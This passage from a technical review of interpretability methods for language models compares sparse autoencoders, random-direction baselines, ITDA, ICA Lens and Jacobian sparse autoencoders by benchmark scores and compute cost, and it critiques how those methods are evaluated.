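| Accuracy of written descriptions of entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from single entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third tests.

Soft-frozen directions start out random but can still learn a lot. Each must stay within 37 degrees of its start, but in a space of 2,304 dimensions it can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from between 0.72 and 0.74 to between 0.57 and 0.62. Only the concept detection score stayed the same, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out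 that with 73,728 entries to choose from in Gemma-2-2B, some will match a concept by chance.

The baselines don't save much compute either, because they were trained on the same 500 million tokens and fixing the decoder only avoids computing its gradient.

Korznikov and colleagues describe the results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Some other measurements suggest that the training finds real structure. *ICA Lens* compared directions by how far the activations along them depart from a normal distribution. Activations along a selective direction should depart far from normal, because the direction responds strongly in only a few contexts. Those along the directions of public autoencoders departed much further than those along random directions, although the autoencoders weren't trained for this. Repeating the measurement on soft-frozen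 directions would be informative, since they might also score higher than random ones.

The experiment weakens the case for training a dictionary, but it isn't evidence for using singular vectors, which would have to pass the same tests. The nearest evidence comes from principal component analysis, which applies the SVD to the activations and so ranks directions by variance. *ICA Lens* reports that these directions were consistently worse at detecting concepts than directions chosen because the activations along them depart from a normal distribution. Jacobian singular vectors are ranked by their effect instead, so they might do better or worse.

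### Cheaper ways to build a dictionary

Two methods that use neither gradient training nor derivatives need less compute than either spectral methods or training sparse dictionaries. One is *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025), which builds a dictionary out of actual activations. It decomposes each new activation by matching pursuit, which finds the dictionary entry most correlated with the activation, subtracts that component, and repeats the search on the remainder. If the remainder is too large after a set number of rounds, ITDA adds the activation itself to the dictionary.

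Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0) and the next activation is (3, 4). Subtracting the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which has a squared length of 16. If the threshold is 10, the activation is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8) and added to the dictionary. Each entry is stored with its source text and token, which serve as a provisional label.

Building an ITDA dictionary on GPT-2 Small took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for a sparse autoencoder. That is 1.7 to 6.7 percent of the time, though Leask and colleagues describe it as 1 percent. The amount of text needed is closer to that figure, at 1.2 million tokens instead of hundreds of millions.

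They also built dictionaries for the Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion weights on a consumer GPU, using a million activations collected separately. Running a million tokens through the first half of the larger model takes 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 2,000 times fewer than computing its averaged Jacobian at the middle layer. The only evidence of quality at this size is three hand-picked entries from the 70-billion-weight model, including one for words of surprise, because collecting enough activations for the standard benchmarks would have taken too many resources. Anyone testing singular vectors on such a model would face the same obstacle.

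In tests on smaller models, ITDA reconstructed Pythia activations better than the earliest type of sparse autoencoder but worse than more recent types, and it reconstructed Gemma 2 2B activations much worse than the public autoencoders did. Leask and colleagues don't recommend ITDA as a general replacement for trained autoencoders where those are available.

*ICA Lens* uses independent component analysis, a classical method that rescales the activations to vary equally in all directions, then searches for the rotation that makes their distributions along the axes least normal. The method needs a million activations per layer. Standard software often failed on language models because a few activations are extremely large and a few components never converge. Rescaling every activation to length 1 and accepting a result once 95 percent of the components had converged increased the number of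 successful layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 of 12 to 10. For the remaining layers, the method looks for fewer components.

The search took about 230 rounds per layer on GPT-2 Small. If it took as many at width 4,096, the middle layer of Llama 3 8B would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, including those for computing the activations. That is roughly 300 times fewer than training the 500-million-token dictionary takes and 180 times fewer than computing the averaged Jacobian takes.

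The resulting directions were competitive with public sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and consistently better than ITDA's. They also outperformed public autoencoders at removing one concept while leaving others intact when the intervention used a small to medium number of directions. Like the SVD, the method gives at most as many directions as the model has dimensions, and *ICA Lens* presents it as a complement to sparse autoencoders, not a replacement. For finding directions with little compute, it is a stronger competitor to the averaged Jacobian than the sparse autoencoder is. Determining what a direction does to the output still requires a derivative or an intervention.

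### Dictionaries trained with a Jacobian

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) combine derivatives with dictionaries in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They train one dictionary on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and add a penalty on the Jacobian that connects their coefficients. The penalty favors dictionaries in which each output entry depends on only a few input entries.

The Jacobian has 32,000 rows and 32,000 columns, which makes a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But each dictionary allows only 32 active coefficients per token, so only a 32-by-32 block can be nonzero. For the simple MLPs of GPT-2 and Pythia, Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes this block with three matrix multiplications and no backward passes.

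Training a pair of autoencoders with the Jacobian penalty on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes for 100 million tokens, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder. Two ordinary autoencoders would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about 9 percent, and the rest of the increase comes from training the second dictionary. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than with ordinary autoencoders, and the dictionary entries were about as easy to interpret.

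Farnik and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer with random weights, and found much sparser Jacobians in the trained one. The usual benchmarks lack this kind of control, but the result may be flawed. The researchers count the Jacobian entries that exceed a fixed size, and fewer would exceed it if training merely made the MLP's output smaller. A measure that ignores overall scale, such as the largest entries' share of the total, would settle this. The method also relies on the formula to keep computation low, and the formula would need a second term for the gated MLPs in Llama and Gemma.
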